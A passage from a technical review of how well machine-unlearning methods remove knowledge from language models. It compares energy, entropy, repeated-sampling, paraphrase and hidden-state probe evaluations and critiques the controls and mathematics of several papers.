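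Minut and colleagues argue that the two values should be equal in a correct model of language. But the overall level of the logits cancels out in the probability of a text, so a difference between the two values doesn't show that the model's probabilities are inconsistent. The case for spilled energy therefore has to rest on experiments.

The definition can also be written as

$$\Delta(x,v) = -\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x) + F(x) - F(xv),$$

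which is the improbability of the token plus the drop in energy from one step to the next. The obvious question is how much the second part adds to the first. The comparisons in the paper include the raw logit of the token, but not its probability.

The experiments cover nine benchmarks, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and questions that test for gender bias. Another language model first located the words in each response that contained the actual answer. Minut and colleagues then compared spilled energy with free energy (which they call "marginal energy"), the raw logit, and probes trained on hidden states. The spilled-energy and free-energy scores are the lowest values among the answer's tokens, and the raw-logit score is the highest. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors. The probe's figure is an average over probes trained on each of the nine datasets, so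 most of them were tested on a task they weren't trained on.

| Model | Spilled energy | Free energy | Raw logit | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Spilled energy worked well for factual recall, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.92 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. It was close to chance on Winogrande, a test of common-sense pronoun resolution, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.55. For the Llama Instruct model, a probe trained on the benchmark it was tested on beat spilled energy on five of the nine benchmarks.

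The results depend heavily on which tokens are included. Minut and colleagues note that punctuation and the first words of sentences often have high spilled energy in correct answers, because many continuations are plausible there. Taking the highest value instead of the lowest also reduces spilled energy's average for the Llama Instruct model from 0.73 to 0.50. For the base Llama model, an appendix shows that the raw logit scores 0.73 when the lowest value is used, compared with 0.69 for spilled energy using the same method.

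The free energy results are more relevant to unlearning because Yang and colleagues use this score. Its AUROC on TriviaQA ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. For Mistral 7B Instruct, however, it was 0.98 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.19 on IMDB, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive. An AUROC of 0.19 means that energy separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but in the opposite direction, so low energy went with errors rather than with correct answers, as it had on MNLI. Anyone who wants to use energy as a sign of knowledge would have to establish which direction applies to their questions.

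Unlike free energy, spilled energy can rank candidate answers that differ only in their last token, such as "historical fiction" and "historical romance", because it depends on that token's logit. Minut and colleagues ran a similar test on sums of 13-digit numbers, comparing each correct result with one containing a random error. Spilled energy separated the two reliably, even when the error was 10 or less. However, none of their models had undergone unlearning. A method like NPO lowers the probability of the right answer, which would directly raise the first part of the score.

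*HalluField* (2025) examined related quantities in three small models. Changes in energy and in entropy were both higher for invented answers than for correct ones, but how well they separated the two varied with the sampling temperature. The method therefore combines measurements from several temperatures.

### Entropy and an independent test

Entropy measures how widely a model's probability spreads over the possible next tokens:

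$$H(x) = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Like MSP, it does not change when the same constant is added to every logit. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) built an error detector from the average and highest token entropy in an answer. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, it did better than all other detectors that need only a single pass and no access to the model's internals. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that sample many answers. A good single-pass detector therefore does not need the overall level of the logits.

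*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) applies entropy to unlearning, with a control that the energy experiments lack. It compares 50 questions and answers about real facts with 50 that GPT-5.5 wrote about made-up facts, which no model could have learned. At the tokens that state the fact, entropy was much higher for the made-up facts. Existing unlearning methods also raised entropy on the facts they targeted. The paper concludes from these results that an unlearning method can aim for maximum entropy when no retain-only model is available.

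The comparison supports entropy as a rough indicator, but real and made-up facts also differ in how familiar their subjects are, and an unfamiliar subject could raise entropy by itself. Maximum entropy is the wrong target if the aim is to match a model that never learned the fact, because such a model would still favor common genres for Carmen Montenegro.

A harder test is to tell forgotten facts from facts that a model never saw. Berta and Cerquitelli, in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, attempted this for a 2026 shared task about fictional people in several languages. For each question, their system had to classify the fact as kept, unlearned or never learned, without information about which unlearning method the organizers had used. They recorded the raw logits at every step of the model's answer, summarized them by their average, spread, extremes and entropy, and trained a classifier on these statistics.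 The largest logit determines the energy to within the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so the classifier had a close approximation to energy as well as entropy itself.

Berta and Cerquitelli's system did poorly. They report macro-F1, which averages a combined measure of precision and recall over the three categories and has a maximum of 1. For single facts, the system scored 0.29 with a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.28 with a 3-billion-parameter model, while the organizers' baseline scored 0.27 with both. Averaging over all the questions about a person raised the system's scores to 0.32 and 0.33, against baselines of 0.28 and 0.29. With three equally common categories, random guessing would score about 0.33.

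Successful unlearning could in principle lower the scores, since perfect erasure would make forgotten facts indistinguishable from facts the model had never seen. Even then, a classifier that recognized every retained fact and guessed between the other two categories would score about 0.67 if all three were equally common. Berta and Cerquitelli see a useful signal in their improvement over the baseline, but the improvement is small. For whole people, it was 0.043 with the larger model, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.044.

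## Tests of what unlearned models say

Behavioral tests check whether a model's answer contains the forgotten fact, whereas energy and entropy measure only how confident the model is. The simplest behavioral test asks the model each forget-set question once, in its original wording, and compares the reply with the stored answer. A model can pass this test and still give the fact in different words, on another attempt, or in reply to a related question. It may also have lost knowledge that nobody asked to remove.

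### Rephrased answers

One TOFU question asks in which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa, another fictitious author, typically writes. The original model answers that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning with NPO, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answers, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer has fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and its word overlap with the model's reply from 1.00 to 0.20. These usual scores suggest that the model has forgotten the fact, although its reply is still correct. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls such cases spurious unlearning.

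They trace the problem to softmax. Probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever the target answer loses, other answers gain. The gain is also uneven. Suppose a small gradient ascent step of size $\eta$ acts directly on the logits. It lowers the target token's logit and raises the logit of every other token $v$ by $\eta\,\pi_\theta(v \mid x)$. For two alternatives $v$ and $w$, the change is therefore

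$$\Delta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(w \mid x)} = \eta\left(\pi_\theta(v \mid x) - \pi_\theta(w \mid x)\right),$$

so the likelier alternative pulls further ahead. NPO pushes in the same direction.

As an invented example, suppose the reply starts with "Hsiao" with probability 0.90, "She" with 0.08 and "In" with 0.02. If unlearning lowers "Hsiao" to 0.10 and the other two keep their proportions, "She" rises to 0.72, and under the formula it would rise further. The model then continues the sentence from "She", a beginning that is not in the forget set. Because all texts share the model's weights, the update may also make "English" less likely after this beginning, but the loss does not require it.

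English is also an easy guess, so this one reply could come from a model that never read about the author. Li, Wang and colleagues collected broader evidence by generating many answers to the forget-set questions from the original model and sorting them into three bands by probability. They then used a language model to rate how close each answer was in meaning to the original one. Answers in the most probable band were the closest. NPO's answers were slightly less close than these, but considerably closer than those of a retain-only model. During training, both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the most probable answers even more likely. This effect lasted with NPO, but with gradient ascent it later disappeared as the model broke down.

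As a remedy, Li, Wang and colleagues propose unlearning the model's own confident answers along with the stored ones. One version samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. The other replaces the target token with a mixture that gives weight $1-\lambda$ to the target and splits the remaining $\lambda$ among the model's $k$ most likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities.

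The token version does less than its description suggests. If those $k$ tokens have a total probability of $P_k$, the same small step changes the logit of an alternative among them by $\eta\,\pi_\theta(v \mid x)(1-\lambda/P_k)$, which is still a rise if $\lambda < P_k$. When the $k$ tokens hold nearly all the probability, the step is almost the same as a gradient ascent step multiplied by $1-\lambda$. Smoothing the model's predictions first, which the paper allows, would change this. The version that samples whole answers doesn't have this weakness, and it did better in nearly all of the TOFU comparisons. On the 10 percent split, its overall score with an 8-billion-parameter model was 0.64, against 0.63 for NPO and 0.65 for the retain-only model. That score comes largely from the kind of measures that missed the rephrasing. The stronger evidence is that a judge model rated the new method's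 answers as both more natural and further from the original ones.

Another solution is to specify where the probability should go. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on vague but relevant replies. For example, a question about how to contact someone gets an answer about "conventional electronic communication channels" instead of an email address. On TOFU, GPT-4o rated the fluency of answers at 4.76 out of 5 after ReLearn and 1.25 after NPO. NPO had the higher forgetting rate, 1.00 against 0.81, but garbled text contains no facts and so counts as forgetting. NPO also preserved much less of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, 0.54 against 0.98. Like training on refusals, ReLearn only teaches a substitute for the original answer.

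### Repeated sampling

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, but deployed systems usually sample their replies, and users can ask again. If each sample has a 2 percent chance of revealing a fact, a test with one answer per question would usually miss it, but the chance that at least one of 64 samples reveals it is $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or about 73 percent.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turn this into a measure. If $S_1, \dots, S_k$ are the scores of $k$ independent answers to a question, each between 0 and 1 and higher when the answer reveals more, then

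$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right].$$

For a yes-or-no score, this is the chance of at least one leak. To estimate it, they draw $n = 200$ answers per question. If $c$ of them leak, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that include a leak. This varies less from run to run than drawing just $k$ answers and taking the worst.

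On TOFU, a separate language model checked whether each answer implied the true one. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the 10 percent split, with sampling from the full distribution. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and RULE is a method the paper introduces.

| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
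| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Retain-only | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. However, the retain-only model, which never saw these authors, still produced the right answer at least once in 128 attempts for 62 percent of the questions, because many answers are easy to guess. Only the excess over the retain-only model's results is evidence of residual knowledge. The excess is 0.21 for GradDiff and 0.12 for NPO, and BLUR-NPO is below the retain-only model throughout. Something similar happens in one of the paper's MUSE examples, about a bus route to the Polish town of Hel that was renumbered from 666 to 669. NPO's greedy answer is irrelevant text, and one of its 64 samples contains 669, but so does one from the retain-only model.

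The growth of the scores as more samples are drawn also shows that leaks are concentrated in certain questions. If every question leaked at NPO's average rate of 0.206 per sample, 16 samples would reveal the answers to 97 percent of them, but the measured figure is 56 percent. An average over questions can therefore hide a few facts that the model often reveals.

Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling restricts the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds $p$. With $p = 0.2$, leakage on TOFU barely rose with more samples, even at a temperature of 1. This is expected, because when the most likely token has a probability above 0.2, it is the only one available. With $p = 1$, leakage rose with more samples even at a temperature of 0.2. Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that once the model samples the first sensitive token, it often generates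 the rest of the answer with high confidence.

On the news part of MUSE, NPO's word-overlap score rose from 0.23 with one sample to 0.94 with 128. On WMDP's biology questions, leakage after RMU also rose when sampling was more random. Guessing matters even more on these questions, because picking at random among four options gives at least one right answer in eight attempts 90 percent of the time. NPO's accuracy stayed at 26 percent regardless of the number of samples. When "I don't know" was added as a fifth option, the model chose it over 90 percent of the time, and without options it wrote gibberish.

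RULE repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds any leaked answers to the forget set. It reduced leakage to 4 percent at 128 samples, compared with 62 percent for the retain-only model. A gap this large could reveal which answers the developer removed.

A rare leak matters more when the user can recognize the correct answer. Someone who can test passwords needs only one correct sample among 128, but several different answers about an author's genre may tell the user little. Leak@k measures only whether the right answer appears, while the ranking definition of knowledge requires the model to favor it over wrong answers.

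### Other wordings and linked facts

Sampling repeats the same question, but a model can also reveal a fact when asked a different question. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) builds its questions from a knowledge graph, a network in which each link represents a fact, such as (France, capital, Paris). For each fact to be forgotten, it includes a direct question, paraphrases, an inverse question that gives the object and asks for the subject, and questions that need two or three linked facts. It also includes questions about unrelated facts about the same subject, which the model should keep. The unlearning methods train only on the direct questions.

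Their main score is 1 minus the word overlap between the model's answer and the true one. The table gives the overlap itself, so lower numbers mean more forgetting in every column except the last. Their own method, NEDS, is NPO plus training on neighboring facts.

| Model | Direct | Paraphrase | Inverse | Multi-step | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 0.926 | 0.894 | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.728 |
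| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 0.365 | 0.405 | 0.791 | 0.594 | 0.938 |
| Llama-3-8B, NEDS | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.275 | 0.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.636 | 0.418 | 0.653 |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.270 | 0.002 | 0.717 |
| Mistral-7B, NEDS | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.438 | 0.001 | 0.839 |

On Llama, NPO removed more than half of the overlap on direct questions but only about an eighth on inverse ones. Paraphrasing the direct questions made little difference. On Mistral, overlap was also hardest to remove on inverse questions, where even NEDS left most of it. A developer who tested only direct questions and their paraphrases would have missed the overlap that remained on inverse ones.

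The multi-step results are harder to interpret. A model needs every link in the chain to answer correctly, so a wrong answer does not show which link it lost. Mistral already did poorly on these questions before unlearning. A right answer may come from facts that the developer never asked to remove. The scores measure word overlap, and their rise on retained facts after NPO suggests that they depend on an answer's form as well as its content.

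Another benchmark, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), also finds that forgotten facts leak through alternative chains of reasoning. They are often easy to recover, in some cases more easily with multi-step questions than with direct ones. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) extends the testing of paraphrases with 52,916 rewordings of TOFU's questions. It sorts them into 25 types, including a control that leaves the question unchanged, and translates them into 40 languages.

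### Knowledge lost by accident

Unlearning can also remove too much. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) measured how far the damage spreads by comparing models' perplexity before and after unlearning, using 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, covering ten subject areas. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it rises when a text becomes harder for the model to predict. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity rose on average 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same subject and 2.4-fold on other subjects. The increases were much smaller with NPO, but followed the same order.

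Multiple-choice questions about the same passages showed less damage. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forgotten passages, from 61 to 52 percent, compared with 3.6 points on other passages about the same subject and 2.9 points on passages about other subjects. Most of the facts in a text can therefore remain available after a large rise in perplexity. Su and colleagues could also predict much of the relative damage before unlearning, mainly from how similar the texts were. For this model, their best predictor explained about 80 percent of the variation on subjects it was not trained on.

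Averages of this kind may miss severe failures on particular questions. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) searches for such failures. It defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the forget set does not answer, and that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly. The first search takes keywords from the forget set and generates harmless questions around them. The second uses reinforcement learning to train another language model to write questions, rewarding it when the unlearned model replies with gibberish and when the questions are varied. A filter then removes invalid questions and those that overlap with the forget set.

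A judge model graded the replies from 1 to 10. On the keyword questions, the share of replies with the lowest grade rose from zero to between 32 and 75 percent, depending on the unlearning method. For RMU it was 46 percent, although the model's accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5 to 57.4 percent. The RMU model could not coherently explain, for example, how virology relates to fields such as medicine and biochemistry.

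In the second search, 74 of RMU's 75 replies (98.7 percent) received the lowest grade. The search kept only questions that had already produced a reply with that grade, so the result shows that such failures exist and are reproducible, not how often the model fails on ordinary questions. The keyword questions are better evidence of how common the failures are near the forgotten topic, because Ko and colleagues did not select them for failure.

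The holes were hard to repair. Ko and colleagues applied LLMU, a gradient ascent unlearning method, and then trained the model on good answers to the questions it had failed. Its average grade on the keyword questions rose from 3.5 to 7.5, but they found more holes when they searched again, and 10 percent of its replies to harmful prompts were harmful again. Adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning did not prevent new holes either.

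### Damage to unrelated names

Unlearning could damage knowledge that seems unrelated to what was removed, because a model may represent the two in overlapping ways. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, tested whether unlearning spreads through this overlap. They compared the hidden states that a Llama and a Qwen model compute for different names and terms. Then they unlearned one group and asked each model about others that it was supposed to keep. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

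The average score fell by 0.331 for things whose hidden states strongly overlapped with those of the unlearned group, and by 0.082 for unrelated things. Unlearning the same number of randomly chosen things instead lowered the first group's score by only 0.052. This comparison did not control for how thoroughly the model forgot what was unlearned, so stronger forgetting could explain part of the difference.

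*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment, which varied the overlap itself. The researchers trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia text, but for a different share of each model's training, from none to all of it, biology articles could change only a small set of weights. The larger this share, the further apart the model's hidden states for biology and for other topics were. The researchers then unlearned biology from all six models. For the same increase in loss on biology, the models with the most separated hidden states had about four times less damage elsewhere than the model trained without the restriction under WGA and RMU. Under a third method, the damage was 1.3 times less, but the error ranges overlapped.

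Because the text and the unlearning methods stayed the same, the difference must come from the models, though not necessarily from the overlap alone. The special training also concentrated biology in fewer weights, which could make it easier to remove by itself. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change the overlap without possibly changing other properties.

### What answers cannot settle

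If a model gives a forgotten fact clearly more often than a retain-only model does, it still has some of the knowledge. But a model that never gives the fact may still have it too. A model unlearned with NPO produces gibberish on WMDP, which scores zero for leakage however many samples are drawn, whether the model has lost the biology or only the ability to put it into words. The same doubt applies to accidental losses, since a model that cannot write a coherent sentence about virology may still encode a good deal about it.

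Another of Ko and colleagues' repairs shows how misleading silence can be. Their unlearned model gave no harmful replies to the test prompts. They then trained it to match the original model's output probabilities on the harmless questions it had failed, and 90 percent of its replies to the harmful prompts became harmful. The questions had passed a filter against overlap with the forget set, so the training is unlikely to have taught the harmful content afresh. (A later section deals with further training as a test in its own right.)

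More prompts and samples would detect more leaks, but as the theory section showed, two models can have identical output probabilities even when only one encodes an author's genre in its last hidden state.

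## Reading hidden states after unlearning

Researchers train probes on a model's hidden states to find knowledge that never reaches the output. After unlearning, it is hard to separate what a probe finds in the model from what the probe learned during its own training.

### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

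$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

To look for genre information in a model trained on TOFU, a researcher could run the model on questions about many authors and record the hidden state at the last token of each question. Training the probe would adjust $w$ and $b$, but none of the model's own weights, until $p$ is high for authors who write historical fiction and low for the rest. The researcher would then test whether the probe also correctly classifies authors it wasn't trained on. To choose among several genres, the probe would compute one weighted sum per genre and apply softmax.

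A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so even a linear probe can memorize many examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word a random label, the same one each time the word appears, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe should be able to learn them only by memorizing. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

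$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

If a probe got 90 percent of genres and 85 percent of random labels right (invented numbers), its selectivity would be 5 percentage points, and memorization could explain most of its accuracy.

The control is imperfect because accuracy on the control task depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights instead of a trained one. Pimentel and colleagues, who prefer the most accurate probe, object that selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing.

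For unlearning, a more direct control is to train the same probe on a retain-only model. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that a probe's score should not fall to zero even after perfect unlearning, since a probe can find some information about the forgotten data in a model that never saw them. They train several retain-only models with different random seeds and measure, at each layer, how far the unlearned model's probe score is from their average. A score far above the retain-only range suggests hidden knowledge, while one far below it means that the method removed more than retraining would have, which is also detectable.

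Image classifiers show how much this control matters. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made classifiers forget whole categories of images, then trained a linear probe on the last hidden layer to recognize all the categories, including the forgotten ones. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the forgotten categories, in percent, for three image collections, and its last three rows are unlearning methods. After unlearning, the classifiers themselves correctly labeled at most 1 percent of the images from the forgotten categories, except for SCRUB on Tiny-ImageNet, at 5.5 percent.

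| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 category | CIFAR-100, 1 category | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 66.1 |
| Retain-only | 77.4 | 85.2 | 30.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| Random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 57.8 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that many methods leave the forgotten categories readable in the hidden states. The Tiny-ImageNet column supports this conclusion, because all three methods score far above the retain-only model. On CIFAR-100, the retain-only model has the highest score in the column, even though it was never trained on the category. It had learned to distinguish 99 other kinds of image, and those features are evidently enough for a probe with labeled examples to identify a new kind. On CIFAR-10, only training on random labels scored clearly above the retain-only model.

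A language model that was never trained on text about Carmen Montenegro may still have learned general features of names, countries and book titles that help a probe predict her genre.

### An audit that splits information into parts

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used linear probes to study how much of what the original model encoded remains after unlearning. The probes predict a membership label $Y$, which is 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise. On TOFU and MUSE, probes at individual layers could still predict this label after each of the major unlearning methods they tried.

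To compare the models before and after, they write $B$ for the original model's hidden state on a text and $U$ for the unlearned model's hidden state on the same text. A framework called partial information decomposition splits the information that $B$ and $U$ together give about $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(Y;B,U) = I_B + I_U + I_\cap + I_{\text{syn}}.$$

$I_B$ is information that only the original model's states provide, $I_U$ is information that only the unlearned model's states provide, and $I_\cap$ is information available from either. The last part, $I_{\text{syn}}$, is available only from both together. The information in each model on its own is then

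$$I(Y;B) = I_B + I_\cap, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_U + I_\cap.$$

Goel and colleagues call $I_B$ unlearned knowledge and $I_\cap$ residual knowledge.

These equations do not determine the parts, because there are more unknowns than equations. One part needs its own definition, and the audit defines $I_\cap$ through two logistic probes that must agree. A probe $f_B$ reads the original model and a probe $f_U$ reads the unlearned one, both at the last hidden layer. If $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the models, and $H_f$ is the average of $-\log f$ for the correct label, then

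$$I_\cap = H(Y) - \min_{f_B, f_U} \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H_{f_B}(Y \mid B) + H_{f_U}(Y \mid U)\right],$$

where the minimum covers only pairs of probes that give the same probability for every text.

Suppose half of the texts belong to the forget set, so that $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If both probes can give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every text, each has an average loss of 0.15 bits and the residual knowledge is 0.85 bits. If the unlearned model's states carry no information about the label, $f_U$ does best by giving each label a probability of 0.5. The agreement rule then forces $f_B$ to do the same, even if it could predict the label better from the original model's states, so the residual knowledge is zero.

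The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU are below, in bits. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the sum of the two before it.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| GradDiff | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
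| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retain-only | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

The order was the same for Gemma and Qwen models, with gradient ascent leaving the most residual knowledge and RMU the least. Goel and colleagues argue that forget quality, TOFU's comparison of truth ratios, gives a false sense of privacy. For Llama, however, forget quality and residual knowledge rank the methods almost identically. They conflict most clearly on Gemma, where RMU has a forget quality of only 0.56 but the lowest residual knowledge.

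### Problems with the audit

To argue that an accurate probe implies information in the hidden states, Goel and colleagues cite Fano's inequality in the form

$$P(\text{error}) \ge \frac{H(Y) - I(Y;Z) - \log 2}{\log 2},$$

with $Z$ for the hidden state. For a yes-or-no label, $H(Y)$ is at most $\log 2$, so the right-hand side is never above zero. The inequality then only states that the probability of an error is at least zero or some negative number, which is true of any probe. A tighter form for two classes does support their argument. In bits, it is

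$$h(P(\text{error})) \ge H(Y) - I(Y;Z), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If the two labels are equally common and the probe is wrong 10 percent of the time, the left side is 0.47, so the hidden states must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the label.

The sums in the table are a more serious problem. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to $I(Y;B)$, which depends only on the original model. All the methods started from the same model, so the sum should be the same in every row, but it rises from 0.63 to 0.89. Random variation between training runs is an unlikely cause, because the sum rises with the amount of unlearning and does the same for Gemma (0.57 to 0.85) and Qwen (0.70 to 0.93). If the original Llama model had 0.89 bits, gradient ascent would have removed 0.48 bits rather than 0.22. At least one of the two columns must therefore be wrong for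 most methods.

Even if the residual figures are right, they also have limited meaning. Goel and colleagues write that residual knowledge near zero could serve as a "robust certificate of unlearning", but they also describe their estimate as a lower bound. A model unlearned with RMU could therefore hold much more than the estimated 0.08 bits, in a form that a logistic probe at the last layer cannot read. The estimate can only show that unlearning failed, and even that requires the probes to agree exactly, while training only penalizes disagreement. Probes that still disagree slightly can reach a lower loss than the definition allows, which inflates the estimate.

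It is also unclear how the membership label relates to knowledge. The paper's example of a text outside the forget set is a question about Yevgeny Grimkov, one of the retained authors. The original model trained on both groups in the same way, so its hidden states can separate them only by content, such as the authors' names. If the test questions are about the same authors as the probe's training questions, a probe could learn these names from a retain-only model just as well, and that model's residual knowledge should be high. If the test questions are about different authors, the names don't help, and a probe should find little residual knowledge even in the original model. Neither case explains how the original model can have at least 0.63 bits and the retain-only model 0.002. The figures would make more sense if the original model had never seen the comparison texts.

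The label records which set a text belongs to, but the fact to be erased is Montenegro's genre. A method could erase every fact about her and still mark her name as forgotten, as energy-based training does. If the original model's states also identify her as a forget-set author, the two probes would agree and the audit would report residual knowledge.

### Does residual knowledge predict attacks?

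Goel and colleagues compared their scores with the success of two attacks from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). The first attack fine-tunes the model on a few harmless examples, and the second removes a direction from its hidden states. For Llama models, residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with the success of the first attack and 0.45 with the second. For Min-K%++, a membership inference score, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.24. Residual knowledge also predicted attack success better than Min-K%++ for Gemma and Qwen.

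This is the best evidence that the audit measures something relevant, although a correlation of 0.60 explains only about a third of the variation. The comparison also pools models of different sizes, two benchmarks and several unlearning methods. If gradient ascent is weaker than RMU in every respect, any reasonable score would correlate with attack success. A stricter test would compare models unlearned with the same method.

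The two probes can also decide when a deployed model should refuse a question. If $p_B$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities that they give for forget-set membership, the risk score is

$$\text{risk} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_B + p_U)\left(1 - |p_B - p_U|\right).$$

For a question about a book by Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the probes gave 0.95 before unlearning and 0.17 after, so the risk was 0.12. For a question about another author's writing style, they gave 0.92 and 0.85, so the risk was 0.82, above the refusal threshold of 0.48. With RMU, refusing high-risk questions raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83, while refusing questions with high next-token entropy raised it to 0.77. Model utility fell slightly in both cases.

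### Generative probes

A probe for a yes-or-no label cannot show whether someone could recover an actual answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues, whose theorem on insensitive directions appeared earlier, therefore trained probes to write answers. At each layer $\ell$, they replaced everything above it with a new output matrix $W_\ell$, which converts the hidden state directly into logits. The matrix starts as a copy of the unlearned model's own output matrix. Training then minimizes

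$$-\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log\, \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_\ell\, h_\ell(x, y^{<i})\big)_{y^i}$$

over questions $x$ and true answers $y$ from the forget set, where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and the subscript $y^i$ picks out the probability of the correct next token. The unlearned model's weights do not change.

Each probe was trained on 80 percent of the forget-set questions, for up to 50 passes, and tested on the remaining 20 percent. On TOFU, a separate language model checked whether each generated answer implied the true one. For nearly all the unlearned models, the probes revealed more knowledge than the models' own outputs did.

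On the news part of MUSE, the probes recovered verbatim text at several layers, even from models that no longer reproduced the articles. In the last layers, they also answered questions about the articles better than the models themselves did. One question asks in what year the comedian Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO, the model answered 2004, but a probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. (With so few plausible years, one such answer could also be a lucky guess.)

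Reisizadeh and colleagues rewrote WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions as open-ended ones and had a language model grade how much each answer revealed. After unlearning with GradDiff, NPO or SimNPO, the models' own answers scored close to zero, but probes still extracted substantial content from their hidden states.

The probes may have learned the answers from their own training data, which weakens these results as evidence of residual knowledge. TOFU's 10 percent split has 400 questions about 20 authors, so an 80 percent sample contains 320 questions. If the sample is drawn by question rather than by author, the probe is trained on about 16 questions and answers for each author and tested on about four more about the same person. Answers about Montenegro's novels, influences and prizes may well mention historical fiction, and a probe trained on them could connect her name with the genre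 without using any knowledge left in the model. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the output matrix has about 260 million weights, or roughly 800,000 for every training question.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) warns that some tests add so much new information that they re-teach the model what it was supposed to forget. It recommends adding as little as possible. A generative probe does not change the model's weights, but the model and probe together still receive most of the forget set.

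The obvious control is to train the same probe on a retain-only model, using the same questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues list the original and unlearned models among those they probed, but no retain-only model. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the difference between the probe's answers and the model's own comes from residual knowledge and how much from what the probe learned during training. Splitting the forget set by author would also help. Another control could adapt Hewitt and Liang's random labels by giving each author a new, false biography, training the probe on most of it, and testing the probe on the rest. If the probe also recovered the false facts, it must have learned them from its training questions.

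### Training a model against the probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues also use the probes to improve unlearning. Their method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), trains probes at a set $P$ of layers while the model changes to make their task harder. It minimizes

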